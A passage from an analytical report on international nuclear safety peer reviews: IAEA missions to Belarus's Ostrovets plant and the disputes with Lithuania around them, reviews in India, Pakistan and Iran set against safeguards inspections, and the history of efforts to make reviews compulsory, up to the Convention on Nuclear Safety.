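| 24 February–4 March 2020 | Second INIR | Readiness to start up and operate |
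| 25–29 October 2021 | Follow-up to the Pre-OSART | Action on the 2019 findings |
| 5–13 December 2021 | Follow-up to the IRRS | Action on the 2016 findings |

### A regulator still learning its job

The IAEA (2016) called Belarus one of the most advanced nuclear "newcomer" countries, but the IRRS team that visited in October 2016 still found a great deal for the regulator to do. The team had a Finnish leader and an American deputy, and its other reviewers came from countries including Canada, Sweden, Ukraine, Russia and China. The EU sent an observer, but nobody on the mission came from Lithuania.

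According to the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Belarus* (2016), the government planned to start the first reactor within two years. But it still had to develop a national policy and strategy for safety, and to settle how to divide duties between the emergencies and health ministries. Gosatomnadzor needed more technical expertise and had not finished its rules for operating the plant and handling emergencies. The reviewers wanted effective oversight in place "before the plant is placed in service".

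Belarus dealt with most of this, although an IAEA team did not return to check until December 2021, when the first reactor had been on the grid for 13 months. The team closed 22 of the 25 recommendations and 18 of the 20 suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to Belarus* (2021). Substantial changes included a radiation safety law that came into force in June 2020 and divided the work between the two ministries, and a centre that Gosatomnadzor set up to give it technical support (IAEA, 2021).

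The main remaining weakness was that inspectors who had learned their job during construction now had to supervise a working reactor. The team wanted them to have more training. The delay in starting the plant had helped by giving the regulator about two years more than the 2016 schedule allowed.

### What the siting mission could examine

The IAEA responded to the Espoo members' request with a SEED mission in January 2017, which became the most disputed of the reviews. Its six members were four IAEA staff, including a press officer, and two outside experts, from France and Hungary. They worked at the energy ministry in Minsk, according to the IAEA's *Safety of the Belarusian NPP against Site Specific External Hazards* (2017). The Belarusian television channel СТВ told viewers that the team had spent the week in Ostrovets and had found "no violations".

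The team mostly reviewed documents. It read two chapters of the plant's preliminary safety report, first checking which external hazards the Belarusian engineers had ruled out and why. It then compared the conditions that the remaining hazards could produce at the site, such as the strongest wind, with those the plant's designers had allowed for. It also looked at how Belarus would monitor the hazards and what it had learned from the Fukushima accident. The team concluded that Belarus had taken appropriate steps on all of these, and it praised how the engineers had selected the hazards.

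The team's one important doubt concerned earthquakes. Engineers use a curve called a response spectrum to show how strongly an earthquake would shake structures that sway at different rates. Soil strengthens shaking at some frequencies and weakens it at others, so the curve has to fit the soil. The team found that the curve for Ostrovets might not fit at low frequencies.

The team nevertheless concluded that the design covered the earthquake conditions at the site, and suggested only that Belarus document the curve adequately in its final safety report. Those two judgments are somewhat hard to reconcile, because nobody can be sure of a safety margin without knowing how strong the shaking could be, though the margin may have been wide enough for the error not to matter. The operator disclosed the issue in Belarusian NPP (2017), which mentioned ground movement among the subjects on which the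 IAEA had asked for better documents.

Lithuania set out its objections in a note to other EU governments, the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties* (2018). Lithuania had wanted a full-scope mission and wrote that Belarus had "deliberately limited" this one. According to the note, the mission left out the number and distribution of people living nearby, earthquakes, the geological suitability of the site, and the assessment of the plant's environmental effects.

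Lithuania was wrong that the IAEA's review left out earthquakes. The agency's report, which had been public for more than a year, lists seismic and geotechnical hazards in the scope, and the team's sharpest comment was about seismic shaking. The two missions in 2008 had also looked at ground conditions. Lithuania was right that the review did not cover the environmental assessment or the people living nearby, who do not appear in the report's list of subjects.

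The mission did not compare Ostrovets with other possible sites either. Site selection is an optional module of the SEED service, and the host decides which modules it wants. The IAEA's report describes how Belarus began with 74 locations in the early 1980s, cut them to three and chose Ostrovets as the most suitable. This passage is background, not a finding, though readers could easily mistake it for the agency's approval.

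It is harder to tell whether Belarus narrowed the scope to avoid an embarrassing finding. Its officials agreed the scope with the IAEA in July 2016, when both reactors had held construction licences for more than two years. By then, a finding that another site would have been better could only have hurt the government. But there was also an innocent reason to narrow the scope, since the builders could still strengthen the design but could not move the plant.

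Belarus might have avoided some suspicion by describing the mission more modestly. Three weeks before the mission, the energy minister announced that it would "evaluate the construction site", according to BelTA's *Belarus ready to host IAEA's SEED mission in January*.

Belarus rejected the charge that the mission "was not comprehensive". According to Belarusian NPP, the energy ministry replied that it had invited the team in line with the Espoo members' recommendations, to improve confidence between countries. Belarus.by reported that the ministry also published the whole report on its website and sent copies to the Espoo secretariat and the European Commission.

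Greg Rzentkowski, the IAEA director who took part, told reporters that the authorities had taken "due account" of all the external hazards to the plant, according to Belarus.by. The agency did not claim to have settled the argument over the location. Its standard reply to such disputes is that "nuclear safety is a national responsibility", which it repeated in a statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes SEED mission to Belarus*.

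### The Espoo ruling

The members of the Espoo Convention took up the choice of site. They met in Minsk in June 2017 but made no new decision on the plant, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Ostrovets in the focus of the meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties*. Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* (2019) reported that in Geneva in February 2019 they approved the conclusions of the committee that examines complaints. The committee had found that the environmental documents Belarus gave its neighbours contained too little information to justify choosing Ostrovets, and that Belarus had therefore broken three articles of the treaty.

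The Belarusian Foreign Ministry (2019) objected that the treaty did not define how much information was "sufficient" and that the committee had not explained what was missing. It said that Belarus had not had a chance to comment officially on the claims, and that EU countries, which made up most of the membership, had voted out of "bloc discipline" to please Lithuania. It also said the decision had nothing to do with the plant's safety, which lay outside the treaty's mandate.

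Politics clearly played a part in the vote. In *The construction site of the Ostrovets NPP*, Lithuania's Foreign Ministry credited "active diplomatic work" with securing a united EU position. But a second treaty body had reached a related conclusion. The Aarhus Convention gives the public a right to environmental information and a say in decisions, and its members found in 2011, 2014 and 2017 that Belarus had not respected those rights over Ostrovets. After the third finding, the ministry complained in *Meeting of Parties to Aarhus Convention recognizes that Belarus continues to violate* that "neither the public in Belarus, nor in Lithuania" had been allowed a role.

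The Espoo members repeated their finding against Belarus at their eighth meeting, which Lithuania organised, and again in December 2023. The later decision was unanimous and noted that Belarus had made insufficient progress, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). If the decision was unanimous, no country outside the EU formally opposed it, which weakens the complaint about EU bloc discipline.

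Belarus's last objection was its strongest, because a ruling on the documents does not prove that the plant is dangerous. A government can choose an excellent site and still explain the choice badly to its neighbours. Lithuanian politicians often treated the ruling as proof of danger anyway. In Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*, a Lithuanian speaker called the ruling "hard proof" that Belarus had broken international law and linked it to Lithuania's refusal to take the plant's electricity. The headline described the plant as "unsafe".

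But the same reasoning limits what Belarus could prove with its IAEA reports. Good protection against floods and plane crashes does not show that Belarus had compared the possible sites fairly, or that Lithuania could evacuate Vilnius. Lithuania warned in its note that a severe accident would affect the city and up to a third of the country's people.

Lithuania also complained about accidents during construction. In July 2016 workers let the first reactor's pressure vessel slip during a lift, and Rosatom later replaced the vessel. The accident raised doubts about the builders' work and how they were supervised, which neither the SEED mission nor the Espoo proceedings was set up to examine.

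### The EU stress test

After the Fukushima accident, European regulators carried out stress tests to examine how nuclear plants would cope with extreme earthquakes and floods, and with a complete loss of electricity or cooling. Unlike OSART missions, these tests assessed how much the design itself could withstand. Belarus was not an EU member, but in 2011 it committed to carrying out a stress test.

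Belarus took six years to present its national report, submitting it on 30 October 2017. European experts then reviewed it, and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) endorsed their report in Brussels on 2 July 2018. According to Lithuania's note of December 2018, the experts identified "serious deficiencies" and made important recommendations for improving the design. This summary comes from an opponent of the plant, and the word "serious" may be Lithuania's rather than the experts'.

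Lithuania wanted Belarus to carry out every recommendation before starting the plant. The EU had been able to insist on closures in Bulgaria and Slovakia because those countries wanted to join, but it could not insist on this because Belarus was not trying to join. The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020.

A year later, World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets* reported that ENSREG and a second group of European regulators had visited the plant and that their recommendations had been accepted. It did not report how many improvements the operator had completed. Some design improvements take years, so the plant could run for a long time before an accepted recommendation is carried out.

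Belarus had also promised the SEED team that it would finish two studies before commercial operation, one estimating the likelihood of core damage and the other the likelihood of a release of radioactive material. The team had wanted Belarus to consider further improvements once it had the results of these studies and the stress test.

### Getting ready to run the plant

A 15-member Pre-OSART team spent 18 days at the plant in August 2019, according to the IAEA (2019). The outside experts came from Armenia, Belgium, Brazil, France, the Netherlands, Russia, Slovakia and the United States. Russians could take part even though Russia had supplied the reactors, because the rules barred only Belarusians.

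The team made 11 recommendations and eight suggestions, according to the IAEA's summary of the mission. OSART teams at the Russian plants of Leningrad and Kalinin made only one recommendation between them. The comparison is unfair to Belarus in one respect, because a plant that has not opened is bound to have unfinished programmes. But it suggests that the Ostrovets team was willing to criticise its hosts.

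Three problems stood out. Managers were not keeping a close enough watch on commissioning, the long series of tests that shows whether each system works before the reactor starts. Staff needed to do more to keep stray objects out of the pipes and machinery, where a forgotten tool or bolt can jam a valve or damage fuel. The plant also needed a proper programme for learning from its own mistakes and those of other plants.

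The good practices the team identified included an alarm system that could also broadcast spoken instructions to the population, and a radiation shelter for 60 people in the plant's fire department. Another team had spent ten days in October 2018 reviewing the country's emergency plans, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews pre-operational safety at Belarusian plant*.

The second INIR team, which arrived six months after the Pre-OSART team left, had seven members from the IAEA, two from Britain and one from Algeria. According to the IAEA, the team concluded that Belarus was close to completing what it needed to start the plant, but had to improve its institutions and its legal and regulatory framework.

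At the start of 2020, the national electricity company, Belenergo, took over management of the enterprise that operated the plant, and the reviewers advised on how the two should work together, according to Belarus.by's *Five useful practices singled out by IAEA's INIR 3 mission in Belarus*. This was a new difficulty, because a plant needs to be clear about who can spend money on safety or stop a reactor, and Belarus was changing the management arrangement in the year it planned to start the plant up.

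Mikhadyuk said the mission demonstrated his country's "transparency", and Belarus agreed to let the IAEA publish the report, the agency noted. But the government approved a plan for carrying out the recommendations only in February 2021, according to Dalton (2021) in *Belarus / Government Approves Implementation Of IAEA Recommendations*. The first reactor had been connected to the grid three months earlier.

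The Pre-OSART follow-up was also late. The plant had asked for it after about 18 months, but it took place after 26, in October 2021. The six-member team included an expert from Ukraine, which Russia invaded four months later, partly from Belarusian territory. According to the IAEA, the team found that the plant had developed and introduced an accident management programme, improved its control of modifications and fully established its radiation protection arrangements. The plant still had more to do on fire prevention, chemical storage and its general management system.

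The announcement does not list any of the three main problems from 2019 as either solved or unfinished. Both lists give only examples, so the operator may have dealt with all three. But a resident of Vilnius could not learn from the agency's statement whether managers were properly supervising the tests on the second reactor. The lack of an accident management programme in 2019 must also have concerned the reviewers, yet the IAEA did not include it among the main issues it announced that year.

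Belarus used the reviews to improve the plant and the country's nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor. But only Gosatomnadzor could make the improvements a condition for starting up the plant, and in 2016 the IAEA's team judged that the regulator was not yet ready to supervise a working plant.

### Since start-up

In the spring of 2023, while the second reactor was being prepared for service, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, called for the plant to stop operating. According to Telegraf.news, it cited information that something had contaminated the reactor's cooling circuit. The Belarusian energy ministry denied that the plant was unsafe and dismissed reports of faults as false rumours. VATESI had no right to send its own inspectors, so it could not check its information at the plant. The second reactor entered service that November.

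Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, toured the plant on 1 October 2024 with the Belarusian energy and emergencies ministers. He wrote on social media that he was satisfied that the plant was meeting its commitments to safe and reliable operation, and Telegraf.news reported in its headline that he had "confirmed the safety" of the plant. The visit was a tour, not a safety review, and Grossi left no findings for the operator to answer.

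The IAEA's routine visits can cause similar confusion. Its inspectors were at Ostrovets in February 2026 and again on 23 June, when Interfax's *IAEA inspects Belarusian NPP, nuclear research institute* (2026) reported the visit. Both visits were safeguards inspections, not safety reviews. In an April 2026 article about another safeguards inspection, Telegraf.news called Grossi's tour a "similar" check and wrote that safeguards help establish that nuclear installations are safe.

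Lithuania has continued to prepare for an accident at Ostrovets, and in the spring of 2024 it held large civil protection exercises based on that scenario. It does not object to IAEA reviews in general. According to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, it hosted an IRRS mission itself in May 2026 and published the result.

Belarus planned its first full OSART mission for 2026 and asked Russian specialists to help it prepare. In the autumn of 2025, 15 specialists from Rosenergoatom and five of its plants inspected the second reactor using the IAEA's method, according to BelTA's *Belarusian nuclear power plant hosts pre-inspection ahead of IAEA OSART mission* (2025). They covered ten areas, watched scheduled work and reviewed documents. Reform.news' *Test Mission on Operational Safety Under Way at Belarusian NPP* gave 31 October as the inspection's last day. The Russians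 were to send their recommendations in December, leaving the plant some time to act on them before the IAEA arrived.

They were well qualified, because all five plants (Beloyarsk, Kalinin, Leningrad, Novovoronezh and Smolensk) had hosted OSART missions and their staff knew what reviewers look for and how they word their criticisms. Leningrad and Novovoronezh also run the same model of reactor as Ostrovets. But their parent company, Rosatom, gains from a good report because it wants to sell more of these reactors. The rehearsal could help the plant's staff both correct real faults and make a good impression. One of the visitors, from Beloyarsk, praised his hosts' professionalism before the report was written.

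By the autumn of 2026 neither the IAEA nor the Belarusian authorities appeared to have announced that the mission had taken place.

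## India, Pakistan and Iran

In India, Pakistan and Iran, the IAEA's safety reviews carry very different political weight from its safeguards inspections. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges its members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. They allow safeguards inspectors into only some of their plants. Iran joined the treaty, but the IAEA has questioned for more than two decades whether it has declared all its nuclear work, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. All three countries have invited IAEA safety teams.

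Governments may accept safety reviewers because they do not threaten a weapons programme. Reviewers check whether fire doors close and whether staff learn from mistakes, and they have no reason to count the fuel. If so, a government should be willing to admit them to plants that it closes to safeguards inspectors, and to keep admitting them during disputes with the IAEA about weapons.

### India's civilian list

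India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then cut off nuclear help, and India built its own versions of the Canadian power reactor, which runs on natural uranium and uses heavy water to slow the neutrons. Staff can refuel this type of reactor while it is running, so they can remove fuel early, when its plutonium is most suitable for weapons. This makes it important that inspectors can monitor the refueling.

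The nuclear deal that India and the United States negotiated between 2005 and 2008 settled which reactors inspectors could enter. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. In return, supplier countries exempted it from their ban on nuclear trade with states that do not accept full safeguards. India's separation plan of 2006 covered 22 power reactors that were running or under construction. It put 14 on the civilian list and left off four at Kaiga, two at Tarapur and two near Madras. India remained free to use those eight to make plutonium for bombs, but their exclusion did not mean that they all did.

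Rajasthan 3 and 4, the reactors India later offered for an OSART mission, were on the civilian list and due to come under safeguards in 2010. Safeguards inspectors should therefore have had access to them for about two years by the time the safety team arrived.

### Rajasthan after Fukushima

The Rajasthan mission, India's first, began on 29 October 2012 and lasted just over two weeks. In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, the government said it had decided after the Fukushima accident to seek OSART reviews (*Safety Review of Atomic Power Plants*, 2013). The answer did not mention the nuclear deal, but the deal may still have made the invitation easier, because IAEA staff had already visited the site by 2012.

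Public opposition was another reason. Protests against nuclear plants were growing, and The Statesman's *IAEA team to conduct safety review of two atomic plants* (2012) reported that the review was also expected to address the protesters' fears. The best-known protests were at Kudankulam, near India's southern tip, where Russia was helping to build two VVERs. India offered two reactors of its own design for review, both running since 2000, and did not invite a Pre-OSART team to Kudankulam. People there could learn little about their own plant from even an excellent report on the Indian-designed reactors.

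The outside reviewers came from Belgium, Canada, Finland, Germany, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The Indian reactor was descended from a Canadian design that Canada had come to regret exporting. Romania also runs Canadian heavy-water reactors, so at least two of the countries knew the technology well.

The team reviewed all ten standard areas. According to the IAEA, its most important proposals included inspecting fire doors better, taking better care of cables, and improving the tests that check whether safety equipment works. It also wanted the plant to analyse the root causes of events more thoroughly. The proposal most relevant to Fukushima was to upgrade the site's emergency control centre so that staff could stay there after an accident and monitor the surroundings continuously. The team praised backup connections for cooling water that the plant had added since Fukushima,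 and the operators' regular practice in using them.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in *2 Rajasthan N-reactors get thumbs up from UN watchdog* (2012) that the IAEA had found the reactors to be "among the world's best" and able to survive an accident like Fukushima. The agency's published summary contains neither claim, and the mission did not review the reactors' design.

The government gave parliament a fuller account in *Safety Review of Atomic Power Plants* (Lok Sabha, 2014). It reported 13 good practices and, apparently, seven recommendations and seven suggestions, and described several of each. An IAEA team returned from 3 to 7 February 2014, about 15 months after the mission, for a follow-up visit that the plant's managers had said they would accept. The minister, Jitendra Singh, said the team found significant progress and noted that some corrections went well beyond what it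 had asked for.

Singh also told parliament that the operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, had made the changes at similar reactors elsewhere. The company also runs plants that are not on the civilian list, including reactors of the same size at Kaiga and near Madras. If he was right, which only the company and the government could confirm, the reviewers' advice may have improved safety at plants that no IAEA team had seen.

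In December 2013 an Indian member of parliament asked whether the government would seek similar reviews at every nuclear plant. The government said it had no such proposal and pointed to regular reviews by its own regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, and to other international peer reviews. In May 2022 the IAEA still listed the Rajasthan mission as India's only OSART mission.

India's nuclear regulator reports to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also heads the government department that owns the nuclear operator. An IRRS team reviewed the regulator in March 2015 and acknowledged that it worked independently in practice, according to the Lok Sabha's *Inspection of Nuclear Sites* (2015). The team recommended putting that independence into law. A bill to do so had lapsed with the previous parliament, and in April 2015 the government was preparing to reintroduce it. The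 IAEA's mission calendar lists a follow-up in India from 9 to 20 June 2022.

### Plants open to WANO but not to inspectors

During the 2015 review, the foreign regulators also went to the Kakrapar plant to watch Indian inspectors at work. Kakrapar's two older reactors were on the civilian list, like Rajasthan 3 and 4. By May 2022, no OSART team had visited any of the eight reactors outside safeguards.

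In October 2012 S. S. Bajaj, the chairman of India's nuclear regulator, said that all of the country's nuclear plants had already undergone a WANO peer review, according to Business Standard's *IAEA experts to begin review of nuclear plants in Raj tomorrow*. If he was right, foreign engineers had visited reactors where India did not allow IAEA inspectors, including those at Kaiga and Madras and two at Tarapur.

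This is good evidence that India separated safety from weapons, but it may have trusted only WANO to keep them separate. WANO has no safeguards inspectors and keeps its reports confidential. The IAEA employs both safety reviewers and safeguards inspectors, and a government might not want any IAEA staff in a plant it has deliberately kept outside safeguards. The choice of Rajasthan cannot settle the matter, because almost two-thirds of the reactors in the separation plan were on the civilian list, and a single invitation could easily have gone to one of them for unrelated reasons.

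### Pakistan, from one supplier to another

Pakistan produces plutonium for weapons in military reactors at Khushab, away from its power plants. It had to accept safeguards on the power reactors it imported, so a safety team visiting one sees nothing that safeguards inspectors cannot see. Pakistan's invitations to safety teams are therefore a poor test of whether it would give them more access than it gives inspectors.

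The IAEA lists six missions to Pakistan between 1985 and 2020, including reviews of operating plants, reviews before startup and technical exchanges. The first must have gone to the old reactor at Karachi, since Pakistan had no other nuclear power plant until 2000. Canada had supplied that reactor, but India's nuclear test led Canada to demand stricter safeguards from its customers. In 1976 it stopped sending Pakistan fuel, heavy water and spare parts, and Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself.

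By 1985 the Karachi staff had been running a Canadian reactor for almost nine years without normal support from its designers, so they needed outside advice more than most operators did. An IAEA mission could bring in people with experience of other plants without requiring any government to resume trade with Pakistan. It could not supply spare parts, though, so the reviewers might identify a worn component that the plant could not easily replace.

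Pakistan no longer lacked a supplier by the time of Karachi 2, which China built and which began supplying electricity in 2021. The reactor uses ordinary water under pressure and is about eight times as powerful as the old one. The IAEA sent a Pre-OSART team, evidently in 2020. Its review covered emergency planning, which was especially important because the plant is on the edge of one of the world's largest cities. China also stood to gain from a good review, since Karachi 2 was the first reactor of its Hualong One design to operate abroad.

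After the six missions, the agency made only two follow-up visits to check what Pakistan had done. Its list of missions does not give the findings. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists visits in April 2019 to advise Pakistan on preserving its nuclear staff's knowledge, but these were not safety reviews. Pakistan has since supplied reviewers of its own, including the leader of the 2026 mission to Russia's regulator.

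### Bushehr under sanctions

Iran has one working nuclear power plant, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast. A German company began building it in the mid-1970s and stopped after the 1979 revolution. Russia later completed one reactor, a VVER, which joined the grid in September 2011. It produced 1.73% of Iran's electricity in 2020, according to the IAEA's *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a country profile that gives Iran's own account. Russia supplies the fuel and has agreed to take it back after use, so the plant has worried other governments much less than Iran's uranium enrichment has.

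An IAEA team of senior regulators from seven countries came to Tehran in February 2010, before the Bushehr reactor started. Iran was then under United Nations sanctions. According to IAEA (2010), the mission looked only at how the Iranian regulator supervised Bushehr. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the mission found the regulator's staff to be too few, undertrained and underfunded. The IAEA described the mission as "neither an inspection, nor an audit", which helped to distinguish the team from the inspectors investigating Iran's enrichment work.

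A year later a pump failed at Bushehr, before the plant had supplied any electricity. Russia had kept a 30-year-old emergency cooling system. Mark Hibbs, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Moscow Times that the world was "depending on the Russian Federation for policing the nuclear safety" of the reactor.

Iran hosted reviewers regularly after that.

| Review | Subject | Follow-up |
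|---|---|---|
| WANO, 2011 | The plant, before startup | 2013 |
| WANO, June 2015 | The plant: 25 experts, 12 areas | 2017 |
| WANO, 2015 | The operator's parent company | 2018 |
| IAEA OSART, September–October 2018 | The plant: ten areas | June 2022 |
| WANO, November 2019 | The plant: 23 experts, 18 areas | January 2022 |
| WANO, 2022 | The operator's parent company | None listed |

WANO's Moscow Centre organised all of the WANO reviews, so they did little to reduce the dependence on Russia that worried Hibbs. However, the 2019 team included people from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine as well as Russia and Armenia. According to Iran's profile, WANO raised the plant's safety performance indicators from C to B in 2017. WANO normally keeps such grades confidential, and the profile does not explain what they mean.

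The OSART mission was therefore the most independent review on the list. The team made six recommendations and six suggestions, and the IAEA published a report online. In May 2018 the United States had left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The mission ended on 16 October, about three weeks before Washington restored its sanctions on Iranian oil, so Iran had an obvious interest at that time in showing that it ran its plant responsibly. Iran's profile still cites the OSART and WANO reviews as proof that the country prioritises safety.

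### A safety visit in the middle of a quarrel

The IAEA had recorded no follow-up at Bushehr by May 2022. According to the country profile, the IAEA and Iran had planned one for 2021 but postponed it because of the pandemic. The IAEA's calendar lists the new dates as 18 to 22 June 2022.

Those dates fell during one of the worst disputes between Iran and the agency. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three sites and wanted to know where they came from. At the end of May, the IAEA reported that Iran "has not provided explanations that are technically credible", as quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American group critical of Iran's programme. The agency's board rebuked Iran on 8 June. On 14 June, Iran insisted that it was "complying completely" with its safeguards agreement, in a reply published by Iran Watch as *Explanatory Note* (2022).

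The safety visit was due to begin four days after that reply. Iran International's *US Lawmaker Decries Iran’s ‘Egregious Decision’ To Keep Nuclear Monitoring Off* (2022) reported that Iran was still keeping the agency's monitoring cameras switched off in late July. Iran seems to have received some IAEA staff at Bushehr while restricting the work of others elsewhere. This is the strongest support for the idea that governments accept safety reviews because they keep such reviews separate from the question of weapons.

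Caution is warranted because the calendar has no report to download for the follow-up, so outsiders cannot check what the team concluded about the 12 findings. Another reason is that Bushehr was the least contentious part of Iran's programme, so Iran risked little by admitting anyone there, including safeguards inspectors.

A mission to Esfahan is more surprising, because the same complex housed the plant where Iran converted uranium for enrichment. At Iran's request, an IAEA team with experts from Argentina, China and Jordan spent eight days reviewing two very small research reactors there. The IAEA said the operator had improved safety and modernised the reactors. It asked the operator to make the safety committee independent of the reactors' managers, clarify responsibilities, and improve procedures for modifications and maintenance. The mission was probably in 2025, since the operator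 planned to request a follow-up in 2027 and such visits usually happen within two years.

Safety reviewers had therefore worked beside one of the most disputed parts of Iran's programme, but they were there to review only two reactors. These had a combined power of about 30 kilowatts and were used mainly for teaching and research.

### Contact after the attacks

Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, including those at Esfahan, but spared Bushehr. The IAEA had worried most about Bushehr and a research reactor in Tehran, because a strike on either could have released radioactive material. After 12 days of fighting, the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) reported that radiation levels in the Gulf region were normal. The agency relied on data that 48 countries reported to a monitoring network, which it could use without Iran's permission.

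Iran's parliament responded to the attacks with a law restricting cooperation with the IAEA. Two inspectors still watched workers replace fuel at Bushehr that August, with the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to China Daily. The agency could not yet return to the bombed enrichment sites at Fordo and Natanz. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi objected that "there is no such thing as a la carte inspection work," SpaceWar reported. In November the Iranian foreign ministry confirmed that inspections were taking place at Bushehr and the Tehran reactor (Baghishov 2025, *Iran's nuclear playbook faces fresh read by IAEA watchdogs, spokesperson says*).

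These were safeguards visits, which makes it harder to draw a simple line between safety and weapons inspections. Iran let inspectors into a working power plant but kept them out of the places where it had enriched uranium. The location seems to have mattered at least as much as the purpose of the visit. Iran also had a practical reason to let inspectors watch the refuelling at Bushehr, because it needed the plant's electricity and Russia's fuel.

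The United States and Israel began a joint offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026, and in mid-March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Iran reported the incident to the IAEA, which confirmed it and said the reactor was undamaged, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. On 6 April, the agency confirmed that further strikes had landed close to the plant without damaging it. The agency based this conclusion on satellite images and its detailed knowledge of the site, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA confirms impact of recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026).

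The IAEA could still learn whether the Bushehr reactor was intact, but satellite images cannot show whether exhausted operators are skipping checks or whether the emergency diesels have been maintained. An OSART team examines both, and neither Iran nor the IAEA appears to have announced a new OSART mission at the plant since the 2022 follow-up.

Some of the agency's contact went through Russia. Rosatom evacuated many of its staff, mostly from the site of two new reactors, while the specialists needed to run the existing one stayed. In July, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Al-Alam, Grossi said the IAEA had discussed the plant with the Russian government and Rosatom and understood that the evacuated experts were gradually returning. Bushehr had only 25 Russian specialists in early August, according to *Russia's Rosatom plans to beef up personnel at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (Butun,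 2026). By November Rosatom had 180 people there and planned to have 300, according to the Tehran Times article *Rosatom to increase workforce at Bushehr nuclear plant to 300*.

Vestnik Kavkaza's *Bushehr NPP resumes electricity supply to Iran's power grid* reported that Iran, with Rosatom's help, had refuelled and serviced the reactor and reconnected it to the grid on 24 November. Fifteen years after Hibbs's warning, the plant's safety still depended heavily on Russia, and foreign reviewers' knowledge of it was less up to date than before the attacks.

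## Attempts to make reviews compulsory

No worldwide treaty obliges any state to let a foreign safety team into a nuclear power plant. Governments debated requiring this after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, but agreed on weaker measures both times. The United States opposed compulsory reviews on both occasions, even though its officials had wanted the Soviet Union to shut its RBMK reactors. The European Union made safety reviews compulsory, but only for its members.

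### Binding rules after Chernobyl

In 1986 Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards for nuclear plants, with inspections to check that plants met them. According to GAO, the three governments thought this would reduce the risk of accidents and make states more open about their safety rules. Austria and West Germany suggested the IAEA's safeguards inspections and its OSART missions as possible models. The IAEA's Hans Blix was more cautious and thought it might be feasible to turn some IAEA standards "into general binding minimum rules or principles", but nobody had yet proposed specific rules.

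Few countries treated the existing standards as binding even at home. In an IAEA survey of 30 countries in 1983, only nine had officially endorsed them or used them as regulatory requirements, and three of those nine had no working nuclear plant.

In November 1986 the IAEA brought together more than 170 experts from 48 countries, partly to consider whether binding international rules were feasible. The experts concluded that such rules were unnecessary and that safety should remain mainly a national responsibility. They recommended more OSART missions instead.

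The American ambassador to the IAEA said that most countries regarded setting safety standards and inspecting plants as "jealously guarded national prerogatives". US officials also feared that governments negotiating a binding text would settle on the "lowest common denominator", a standard weak enough for everyone to accept. Cost was another objection. The IAEA spent $38 million on safeguards in 1986, and the State Department expected safety inspections to cost more because the agency would need a new group of inspectors who understood many types of reactor. IAEA officials agreed that inspections would be expensive, but thought they would cost a small fraction of what the world spent building and running its 396 power reactors.

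GAO thought that developing countries might oppose an inspection programme if it seemed to compete with the technical help they got from the IAEA, and that states with nuclear weapons might see it as taking resources away from safeguards.

Some members looked for a compromise based on OSART missions, but none of the ideas became a rule. Under one, a state would agree to accept a mission whenever the IAEA asked. Under another, it would invite one at regular intervals. A third would have had the agency's staff tell its governing board when a host had ignored a team's advice.

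By 1991 GAO was recommending that the State Department reconsider its opposition to binding standards and propose giving the IAEA more say over which reactors its teams reviewed. GAO warned that as long as host countries chose the reactors, there was no assurance that teams would see the ones with serious problems.

### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires

In September 1991 an IAEA conference recommended preparing an outline for a safety treaty. Experts drafted the text in seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994, and a diplomatic conference adopted it as the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, according to the conference's record. The convention came into force in October 1996.

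The Convention imposes general duties rather than detailed technical limits. According to the IAEA (2024), these include having safety laws and a regulator, providing enough money and staff, assessing the safety of plants and preparing for emergencies. The Convention applies only to civilian plants. When India signed, it declared that the treaty should cover military plants too, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats.

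Members review one another's reports but cannot send engineers to the plants to check what a government says. Each government writes a national report on the measures it has taken to meet every obligation, and the other governments read it and send questions. The government presents its report and answers the questions at a review meeting, which members must hold at least every three years. The others can press it for a better answer. According to the NRC, members must take part in all of this, both as authors and as reviewers.

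NTI notes that the Convention has no provisions for verification and calls it an "incentive instrument" based on a common interest in safety. The preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state where the plant stands. The review meetings can examine only what governments write and say, although Blix told the diplomatic conference that they would "verify implementation" of the obligations, according to the IAEA's magazine. A right to visit plants would have reopened the argument over sovereignty, and the United States, which had more reactors than any other country, would probably have stayed out.

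Most of the members that answered a 2010 GAO survey said the Convention was useful, and they singled out the duties to have a strong, independent regulator and to write the national report. They were judging a treaty they had chosen to join, but the benefit is plausible, since officials who must explain their safety arrangements to foreign regulators have to examine them first. The last members to make their reports public did so only after the review meeting of March 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*.

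### One plant in ten, chosen at random

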